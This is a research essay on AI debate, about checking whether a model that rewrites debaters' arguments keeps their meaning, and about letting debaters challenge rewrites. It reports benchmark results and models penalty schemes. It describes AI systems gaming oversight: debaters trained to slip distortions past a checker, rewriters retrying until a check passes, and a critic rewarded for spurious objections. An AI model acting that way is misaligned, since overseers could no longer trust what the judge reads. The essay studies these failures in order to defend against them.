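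The check can still provide indirect evidence about step 1. A sentence that is hard to translate once is often hard to translate again, so a disagreement suggests that the first formula may be wrong too. But this evidence depends on the models translating inconsistently, so more consistent models would provide less of it.

*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that formalises students' proofs, found real errors that a round trip could miss in this way. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. When a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the formula would not compile, so the system revised it until it compiled and thereby corrected the student's mistake, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. In a debate, such a rewriter would mostly help the side that makes mistakes, and a round trip that began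 with the corrected formula would not detect the change.

### Entailment in both directions

Comparing x with x′ would reveal the change from "most" to "all". Checking entailment in both directions shows how the claim changed, because the rewrite has added nothing if x implies x′ and lost nothing if x′ implies x.

| Original implies rewrite | Rewrite implies original | Result | Rewrite of "Most patients on this drug recover faster" |
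|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equivalent | More than half of the patients on this drug recover faster |
| No | Yes | Strengthened | All patients on this drug recover faster |
| Yes | No | Weakened | Some patients on this drug recover faster |
| No | No | Changed in another way | Most patients on this drug have fewer relapses |

(The second row assumes that the drug has at least one patient.)

Whether a translation strengthens or weakens a claim matters because a stronger claim is easier to refute but supports more if nobody challenges it. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) reports an audit of 50 reasoning steps for which a solver had confirmed that the evidence implied the claim. The translations of 46 were faithful, three were stronger than the text and one changed the meaning in another way. A conclusion translated too strongly does no harm in its own step if the evidence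 proves it, but it can support a false inference when a later step uses it as a premise.

No solver can test whether one ordinary English sentence implies another, so a model has to estimate it. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model trained for this, and counted two texts as equivalent only if the model gave the implication in each direction a probability of at least 70% and found little sign of contradiction. The "strengthened" label, which would matter most in a debate, was unreliable. The model applied it to 21.7% of the back-translations among rules that passed the solver's test, but only 15.5% among rules that failed. The back-translations copied the wordy predicate names, and the model apparently treated the extra words as extra conditions.

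### Results on 227 Texas rules

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the round trip on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Without repairs, 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the type of rule. If a rule failed, a model identified the first step that had lost meaning, and the system redid that step and all later steps, for up to three rounds.

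| Rules | Model | Passed after repair | Drift among rules that passed | Drift among rules that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Drift means that the entailment model labelled the original and the back-translation contradictory or unrelated. It was 1.4 to 2.5 times as common among rules that failed. A similar gap existed before any repairs, so the repairs did not create it. The measure leaves out strengthened and weakened claims because those labels were unreliable, so it would probably miss a change from "most" to "all". It is therefore unknown how well the check guards against this kind of distortion, the one that worries debate designers most.

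One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formalisations without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful, but so were 8 of the 11 that failed. Many failures therefore came from the back-translation or the second formalisation, not from the formula under test. The four inaccurate formulas each had one detail wrong, such as a qualifier or a numerical limit, and one such detail can decide a debate.

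Repair worked well only when the system identified the right step. GPT-5.2 identified the first step as faulty in 83% of attempts on traffic rules and 97% of attempts on wildlife rules, mainly because it was instructed to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. In a test on the rules that had initially failed, removing this instruction reduced the share from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's failures instead, the share of rules that passed after repair rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife. In a debate, a wrong diagnosis could lead the system to alter a correct formula when the fault was in the back-translation.

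### Hiding the original from the back-translator

A back-translator that has read the original requirement may describe the formula's intended meaning instead of its actual meaning. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by never showing the back-translator the requirement. The back-translator describes the formal text in English, and a separate AI judge compares that description with the requirement. The method uses no second formalisation or solver.

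Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the formal version requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition. A reader who expects sorting may not notice the gap, but a back-translator given only the formal text has no basis for adding that the output must contain the original items.

Amster and colleagues built a test of 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four formal languages. About a third of the pairs contain harmless rewrites, so that an AI judge cannot score well just by detecting edits. The table shows macro recall, which averages the share of faithful texts the judge accepts and the share of defective texts it catches.

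| Formal language | Single call | Single call with guidance | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |

In a single call, the AI judge sees the requirement and the formal text together. The guidance lists harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. Because claimcheck's AI judge also receives this guidance, the middle column is the fairer comparison.

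Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the faithful texts. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the defects, compared with 95.9% for the single call with guidance, so it missed nearly three times as many. Designers who worry more about missed distortions than false alarms might prefer the single call in Lean. Hiding the requirement from the back-translator did help, because the share of defects caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points when the back-translator could see it.

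The benefit also shrank as the AI judge improved. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest one tested, scored between 91.4% and 94.8% in a single call without guidance, and claimcheck came within a point of its single-call score with guidance. Weaker AI judges gained up to 27 points over a single call without guidance. These comparisons may understate the benefit of the best version of claimcheck, because they used a version that also showed the AI judge the formal text and had done slightly worse in the main test.

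Many of the planted defects were also easy to catch because they reversed the whole statement, as 92% did in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq. A missing qualifier such as "usually" would be harder to notice.

An earlier paper, *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), compared three ways of using DeepSeek-V3 to check formalised questions from China's university entrance exam. The round-trip check did not perform best.

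| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation and comparison | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

The figures make most sense if precision is the share of accepted formalisations that were faithful, and recall is the share of faithful formalisations that the check accepted. On that reading, the round trip rejected half of the faithful formalisations, but 93% of those it accepted were faithful. The direct AI judge accepted every faithful formalisation, along with many unfaithful ones. F1 combines precision and recall, so a designer who can accept losing some faithful formalisations might still choose the round trip.

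LeanScorer, Yu and colleagues' method, did better than both without translating the formal version back. It splits the original into premises and conclusions, rates the formal version of each, and rejects the whole formalisation if any part has a major inconsistency. This would suit debate, where one altered premise can decide the outcome and can be easy to miss when judging overall similarity.

### Readings from a grammar, and the option to abstain

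All these checks rely on a language model to interpret English at some point. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) instead uses a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. The system parses the original sentence, works out its possible readings, converts them to logic by fixed rules, and uses a solver to check whether the model's formula matches any of them.

Many sentences have more than one reading. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that all of them read the same one, and a formula for either reading passes. If a complete search finds no reading that matches the formula, the system rejects the formula. If the grammar cannot handle the sentence, or the search runs out of time, the system abstains.

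FOL-Proof made no mistakes on a test of 2,000 long sentences and formulas, half of them altered. Among the alternatives, which used small models, one direct AI judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the altered ones. A round trip that took the majority verdict of three models rejected 98.8% of the altered formulas but accepted only 0.9% of the correct ones.

The drawback is that the system often gives no answer. Clark and Katz used it on three sets of reasoning problems and attempted a problem only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence. All the answers were right, but the system answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions. These problems use simple, controlled English, and FOL-Proof's standard settings exclude words such as "most" and "might", so it would probably abstain on a large share of debate arguments. Abstaining is still better than certifying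 "all" as a translation of "most", and designers could use the abstentions to decide which arguments to leave in English.

Certification also leaves the rewriter some freedom. In five cases, the system accepted a formula that gave "Some A is not B" the meaning "No A is B", an interpretation that the grammar allows but few speakers would intend. If a debater writes "Some guests did not go into the bedroom", a biased rewriter could change it to "No guest went into the bedroom" and still receive a certificate.

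### Why most flags can be false

A check that is right 88% of the time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that it catches 88% of distorted rewrites and accepts 88% of faithful ones, roughly as claimcheck did in Lean, and that 5% of all rewrites are distorted. Among 1,000 rewrites, it flags 44 of the 50 distorted ones and 114 of the 950 faithful ones. The share of flags that are real is

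44 / (44 + 114) ≈ 28%.

The 5% is only an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share of rewrites that are distorted | Share of flags that are real | Share of passing rewrites that are distorted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 28% | 0.7% |
| 19% | 63% | 3.1% |
| 37.5% | 81% | 7.6% |

The 19% comes from a pilot study reported in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), in which that share of formalisations of graduate-level mathematics had changed in meaning. The 37.5% comes from Belem and colleagues, who measured how often models changed the certainty of a scientific finding when paraphrasing it, and is the lowest rate for any model they tested. Using either figure here assumes that the check's accuracy stays the same for these errors, which nobody has shown.

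*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) gives counts for checks on formalised mathematics. On one dataset, reviewers found that 17 of 203 flags from the check on meaning were false alarms. On another, 143 of 367 were false alarms and 184 pointed to real translation errors. Another 21 flags in that dataset concerned statements that were already wrong in the original. Checks that test whether a formula is true will raise many flags on such statements. In a debate, the rewriter should pass on a false claim unchanged so that the opponent can attack it, and the checker shouldn't treat this as a distortion.

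The check can save work even if only 28% of its flags are correct. An auditor who reads the 158 flagged rewrites instead of all 1,000 can find up to 44 of the 50 distortions. But showing the flags to judges would be risky, because nearly three quarters of the flags would cast doubt on a faithful rewrite. They could also influence the verdict if the checker flags one debater's arguments more often.

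### Independence from the rewriter

A second check can remove many false alarms. If two checks have the same accuracy as above and make mistakes independently, both flag about 39 of the 50 distorted rewrites but only about 14 of the 950 faithful ones, so 74% of the rewrites that both flag are distorted. If the checks make identical mistakes, the figure stays at 28%.

Likewise, if a rewriter misunderstands "most inspectors", a copy of it used as the checker may make the same mistake and approve the rewrite. Designers should therefore choose a checker with a different origin, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it may still share some of the rewriter's errors.

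Dai (not Wei Dai), Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, show that a model's repeated attempts can agree on a wrong answer. They asked a model 30 times to formalise a simple programming task. Eight attempts contained the same error and only five were correct, so choosing the most common answer would select the error. They instead have the model formalise each task in two artificial languages with different structures, and accept a formula only if a solver finds the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best of three other methods, one of which was a round-trip check, this raised the share of accepted formulas that were correct by 12.0% on one set of tasks and 42.9% on another. The gains depended on the difference in structure, not merely on using two languages. Agreement between the two versions makes a shared error less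 likely but does not rule it out.

Using a different kind of checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models specialised for judging, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model. FOL-Proof's grammar is more independent because it was not learned from the rewriter's training text. Designers can also plant distortions, as with human auditors, and count how many the checker catches that the rewriter's own model misses.

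### What carries over to debate

Paraphrase and reconstruction produce English, so no solver can compare them with the original. Designers have to rely on a model to judge entailment instead, and debate arguments are looser than laws or exam questions.

Liu and colleagues, who studied the formalisation of statements about computer programs, found two-way entailment too sensitive to differences in phrasing. They replaced it with a comparison that matches the clauses of the original and the back-translation in both directions. They measured each method by how often it gave a correct formula a higher score than an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. Their method reached 65.9%, a direct AI judge 62.2% and two-way entailment 60.8%. But on a small set of statements written by a person, two-way entailment did best, with 73.7%. None of these methods is reliable enough to approve rewrites without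 further review.

A narrower question may be easier to answer. Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini only which of two texts expressed greater certainty, without saying which was the original, and repeated the question with the order reversed. Its answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average of the human ratings, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual rater. Earlier detectors that scored each text separately often missed changes in certainty. A debate checker could ask similar questions about certainty, quantity and who made each claim.

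When the rewriter reconstructs an argument, it supplies implicit premises that the original does not entail, so a strict entailment check would flag every one of them. If the designers exempt premises that the rewriter has labelled as its own, the rewriter can put a distortion in one and the check will miss it. The check should therefore apply fully to the stated premises, and someone other than the rewriter should judge whether the supplied ones are fair to the debater.

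Checks also become less reliable when a system tries repeatedly to pass them. Suppose 90% of the rewriter's attempts at a difficult argument distort it. Of every 1,000 attempts, the 88% check would pass 108 of the 900 distorted ones and 88 of the 100 faithful ones. If the rewriter keeps trying until one passes, the judge will see a distorted version about 55% of the time. Designers should limit the number of attempts and record how many each argument needed. They could also keep one check out of the repair process, as Amrollahi and colleagues did with their entailment scores.

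Training would similarly reward debaters for distortions that the checker misses but not for those it catches, so a check that catches 88% of distortions before training may catch far fewer afterwards. Hiding the original from the back-translator offers some protection because the debater cannot give that model instructions directly, but the model that compares the two texts still reads the debater's words.

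If judges read the original argument whenever its rewrite fails a check, a debater that wins through rhetoric has a reason to write arguments that are hard to standardise. Sending the argument to a second rewriter instead would remove that incentive, but if both rewrites fail, a person would still need to decide what the judge should read.

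## Letting debaters challenge a rewrite

A challenge procedure would let debaters report distortions in a rewrite before the judge reads it. The debater who wrote an argument already knows what it meant, while auditors and automated checks have to infer it. Both debaters also care about the verdict, so whichever of them a distortion hurts has a reason to report it.

### A challenge step by step

Suppose Alice, who accuses Fiona, writes, "Fiona could have gone into the bedroom," and the rewriter turns this into "Fiona went into the bedroom." Bob defends Fiona. A challenge could run as follows:

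1. **Disclosure:** both debaters see Alice's original turn beside the rewrite. The judge sees neither yet.
2. **Objection:** Bob marks "went into" and proposes "could have gone into". If the rewriter had left a claim out, he would mark the missing passage in the original instead.
3. **Response:** Alice accepts the correction or contests it.
4. **Ruling:** if she contests it, a decider compares both wordings with the original and chooses one.
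5. **Record:** the judge reads the corrected text, with a note that the rewriter, not Alice, had written "went into".

Without that note, a judge who learned of the change might think Alice had backed down. The record should leave out rejected objections, because debaters could otherwise use them to put accusations in front of the judge.

The closest existing rules come from experiments at OpenAI in 2019, in which people debated physics puzzles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes rounds in which each debater makes an argument of two to four claims and then objects to parts of the other's. The debater who made a claim can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or contest it. The next round deals with one contested objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. If the debaters concede every objection, the judge should assume that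 there is no obvious objection to the remaining claims.

That assumption would be risky for rewrites, because if neither debater objects, both may have missed a change in meaning. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment left most of the AI's text unchanged even though it made them sound more extreme. The record should therefore not describe an unchallenged rewrite as approved.

### Who rules on an objection

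| Decider | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The rewriter | It has already read both texts, so a ruling costs little | It may repeat the misreading or bias that caused the distortion |
| A second model | It did not write the disputed passage | It may share the rewriter's errors, and debaters can learn to exploit it |
| The judge | The person responsible for the verdict settles what the argument means | The judge has to read the original passage, including its rhetoric |
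| A rule that the author's wording stands | Nobody has to rule, so nobody can rule wrongly | An author can undo any rewrite it dislikes |

Letting debaters challenge a rewrite takes power away from the rewriter, but a debater may dislike a rewrite because it is clear. Barnes and colleagues describe a physics debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but the water spills over only if the total displacement of ice and air increases, and it doesn't. The argument seems to work because "the iceberg" changes meaning halfway through.

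A careful rewriter would have to replace the ambiguous wording with either "the ice" or "the ice and the air", and either choice would expose the error. The author could then object that the rewrite misstates the argument, and the original wording would return under this rule.

Barnes and colleagues deal with ambiguity through cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of how the debate continued, so it can't choose a meaning to suit what was said later. A decider could question a saved copy of Alice in the same way. The copy would still be on Alice's side, so it might claim that she had meant "went into" all along. The original text should therefore count for more than the copy's answer when the two conflict.

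Someone other than the judge could rule on challenges to a rewrite. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates in which debaters could put questions about the wording of a puzzle to a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge but saw neither the debate nor the correct answer. Someone in a similar role could rule on rewrites after reading only the original passage, the two proposed wordings and as much of the surrounding text as needed to understand the passage. This person would not know who had objected, and the judge would not have to read the original.

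People who decide these challenges can make mistakes too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates two ways a human check can fail: the check itself may let a false claim through, or the person may do it incorrectly. A rule such as "keep every hedge" can fail in both ways, because it doesn't cover a changed date and a tired decider can overlook a missing "probably".

A second model could reasonably settle obvious cases, such as a wrong number, and a person could rule on the rest. Disputes over premises that the rewriting model added need a different rule, because there is no original wording to restore.

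### Who has a reason to object

In the example, Alice has no reason to object, since the rewriter has turned her cautious claim into a statement of fact. If only authors could object, they would correct the distortions that hurt them and leave the rest. The remaining errors would mostly favour each argument's author, even if the rewriter's original errors had been random.

Bob therefore needs the same right as Alice to object to the rewrite of her argument. If both can object, one of them will always have a motive to correct a distortion that matters, because debate is zero-sum. That debater still has to notice the distortion and expect the decider to agree.

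Either debater can also abuse the right to challenge a rewrite. Alice might object to an accurate rewrite because it removed her forensic jargon, and insist that "access analysis" was part of her evidence. Bob might object to an accurate rewrite of her best point and propose a weaker version. Barnes and Christiano list deliberate misinterpretation of the opponent among the tactics of dishonest debaters in unstructured debates.

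A debater that expects to lose may also object just to delay the verdict. Barnes and colleagues met this problem in a version of cross-examination for human debaters, who could return to an earlier round if an opponent's answer surprised them. The researchers relied on good faith to stop a losing debater from doing this repeatedly. Designers can't rely on good faith from AI systems trained to win, so they would need to limit the number of objections. Barnes and colleagues limit each debater's objections in a round to 250 characters in total.

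### What a failed objection should cost

A cap limits the number of objections but doesn't make debaters choose justified ones. A penalty for failed objections might. Let p be the chance that the decider upholds an objection, g the resulting gain in the debater's chance of winning, c the cost of making the objection, and f the penalty if it fails. The objection is worthwhile for the debater when

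pg > c + (1 − p)f.

We can measure g, c and f in percentage points of the debater's chance of winning. Suppose making an objection by itself lowers that chance by 1 point, perhaps because it uses up words the debater could have spent on its argument. The table gives the expected net gain from three hypothetical objections.

| Objection | p | g | No penalty | 2-point penalty | 5-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
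| Frivolous: an accurate rewrite removed the debater's rhetoric | 20% | 10 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Justified but subtle: the rewrite dropped a "probably" | 50% | 6 | +2.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Justified and obvious: the rewrite reversed a claim | 90% | 15 | +12.5 | +12.3 | +12.0 |

Without a penalty, all three objections are worth making. A 2-point penalty deters only the frivolous one. A 5-point penalty also deters the objection to the missing "probably", because the debater can't be confident that the decider will recognise the distortion, so a real distortion reaches the judge.

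The penalty that exactly removes the incentive to object is

f = (pg − c) / (1 − p),

which is 1.25 points for the frivolous objection and 4 points for the subtle one. Any penalty between these deters the first without deterring the second. But if the decider upholds only 30% of subtle objections, the second figure falls to about 1.1 points. Any penalty large enough to deter the frivolous objection would then deter the justified one too. Designers would have to improve the decider, because no choice of penalty could separate the two.

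Another option is to charge the debater a fee whether or not the objection succeeds. Barnes and Christiano describe "recursion payments", in which a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose which dispute the debate pursues next. If neither debater will do so, the debate ends. This stops a dishonest debater from raising the same question forever. But a fee raises c for every objection, so it also discourages justified objections that would gain little, even when the decider is almost certain to uphold them. Refunding the fee when an objection succeeds would penalise only failed objections.

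The harshest penalty is to lose the whole debate. Holland and colleagues study a protocol of this kind, developed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which one debater reports an estimate at each step and the other accepts or disputes it. The first dispute ends the debate, and whoever was right about that estimate wins. The stakes then depend on the debater's current chance of winning, w. Success raises this chance to 1 and failure lowers it to 0, so if there is no other cost, the condition becomes

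p(1 − w) > (1 − p)w,

which simplifies to p > w. A debater with an 80% chance of winning should object only if it is more than 80% sure of the ruling, whereas one with a 10% chance gains from almost any objection. If honest debaters are usually ahead, this penalty silences them more than it silences their opponents.

A commenter on LessWrong noticed the same problem in a proposal by Barnes and colleagues for teams of human debaters. A team could accuse its opponents of changing what they had meant, and would win the debate if a teammate could then tell two answers apart. The commenter pointed out that even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a dishonest team should make the accusation as soon as its chance of persuading the judge fell below 50%, because a blind guess would win half the time.

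A small fixed penalty avoids giving the losing side such a strong advantage, as long as it still applies when the debater loses. A penalty that only reduces the chance of winning has no effect on a debater that is certain to lose. Designers could instead subtract the penalty from the debater's reward in training, whatever the verdict.

### Quotations that the rewriter cannot alter

Requiring the rewriter to copy the most important words exactly would prevent some disputes. Two earlier experiments used exact quotations, although neither had a rewriter.

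Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that judges knew they were exact, and listed them in story order. Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. Consultants could also quote the story, so the gap shows the value of having an opponent.

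In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, AI debaters quoted from a story, and a program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. To test what the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues had an AI judge read only the arguments, only the quotations, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters could lie more easily, and most accurate with quotations alone. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

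A debate rewriter could work under the same restriction. A program would check that every quotation in a debater's turn appears unchanged in the rewrite, and send the rewrite back if any quotation is missing or altered. The check should run before judging, because Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even when told not to.

An exact quotation can mislead if it leaves out context. Suppose a witness says, "I thought I saw Fiona in the bedroom, but it was Tom." Alice quotes only "I saw Fiona in the bedroom", and the program marks it as verified. Bob can quote the rest of the sentence, but only if he can read the witness's full statement and has room to reply. The rewriter could also change how the judge understands an exact quotation by altering the sentence that introduces it. Designers could reduce both problems by showing the judge the full sentence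 around each quotation and letting debaters object to how a rewrite presents it.

An opponent can supply evidence that a judge would otherwise miss. In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues studied, which had no opponent, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of wrong verdicts. But opponents don't always choose their evidence well. Khan and colleagues found that the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. In 26% of them, the correct answer was hard to show with any quotations.

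Later experiments often have no hidden text to quote from. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study had no privileged source, so a program would have had nothing to check their quotations against. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the AI judge sees the problem, the proposed answer, and a critic's stance or argument. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics and experimental data in physics. A rewriter could be required to copy a simulation's output exactly, as it would a quotation.

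Designers could also extend the protection to a debater's own words. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues describe, a debater can number a passage and refer to it later, and the judge can trust that the reference reproduces the passage. Each debater could also mark one sentence per turn that the rewriter must not change. This would protect "Fiona could have gone into the bedroom" without the debater having to challenge the rewrite. Debaters could also use the marked sentence to get rhetoric to the judge unchanged, so it would have to be short.

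### Restating an opponent and confirming a summary

The idea that people should check how others present their arguments is much older than AI debate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised a set of rules for criticism that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. In the version quoted by The Marginalian (2014), the first rule is to restate the other person's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." Dennett adds in *Follow Rapoport’s Rules* that this goal is not always achievable. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport’s First Rule and Efficient Reading*, notes that scholars almost never follow the rule and that doing so may often not be worth the effort.

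The rule suits a critic who might otherwise caricature an opponent, but it is a poor test of whether a rewrite is faithful. A debater would be most grateful for a restatement that made its argument stronger than the original. A debater that wanted to obstruct the process could also reject every restatement, including faithful ones.

Arbitration offers a more practical precedent. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute accept a private decision-maker instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes in November 2025 and has since extended it to commercial ones. It handles two-party cases that depend only on documents, and both parties must agree to use it. The AI summarises the parties' submissions and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite.

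The parties check the AI's summaries before the decision. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, they first confirm or edit the summaries of their claims, exhibits and legal sources. They can then comment on the AI's summaries of the whole case, including the parties' positions and the key issues, and the human arbitrator receives these comments. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* also states that the parties give their confirmation before their information goes to the human arbitrator. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports that this step exists because parties often feel that a judge or arbitrator has not properly understood their evidence or arguments.

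However, the parties do not see the AI's later analysis of the key issues or its draft award, both of which could influence the decision. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), they have ten business days after the award to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. If the AI summarises a claim correctly and then misreads it in its analysis, the parties depend on the human arbitrator to notice. In a debate, the debaters should therefore check the exact text that the judge will read, and no model should rewrite it afterwards.

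The association reports that the system resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by at least 35%. The association does not appear to have published how often parties correct a summary or whether their corrections change the award. The system is therefore evidence that a review stage can work in practice, but not that the review catches distortions.

### Testing challenges with AI debaters

Nobody appears to have tested whether AI debaters would make good use of a right to challenge rewrites. Wells and colleagues trained a critic that learned to win by raising spurious objections to correct solutions, which suggests that debaters might also attack faithful rewrites if a weak decider rewarded them for it. But the decider would be comparing two short passages, which is easier than checking a mathematical solution.

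Researchers could test challenges by planting distortions in rewrites of debates with known answers. Some distortions would help the author and others the opponent, and many rewrites would stay accurate. The researchers would record how often debaters objected to distortions that harmed them, how often either debater objected to an accurate passage, and how often the decider ruled correctly. These figures would give realistic values for p. Comparing verdicts with and without challenges would show how much objections change the outcome, and whether judges treat a corrected argument differently from one that never needed correcting.

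The researchers would need to repeat the test after training the debaters under the procedure. Untrained debaters might object only when they find a real error, because nobody has yet rewarded them for doing anything else. The repeated test would show whether debaters learn which false objections the decider tends to uphold, and whether penalties teach them to keep quiet about subtle distortions. If debaters choose to attach the result of an automated check to an objection, the test should also measure whether the decider gives that result too much weight.
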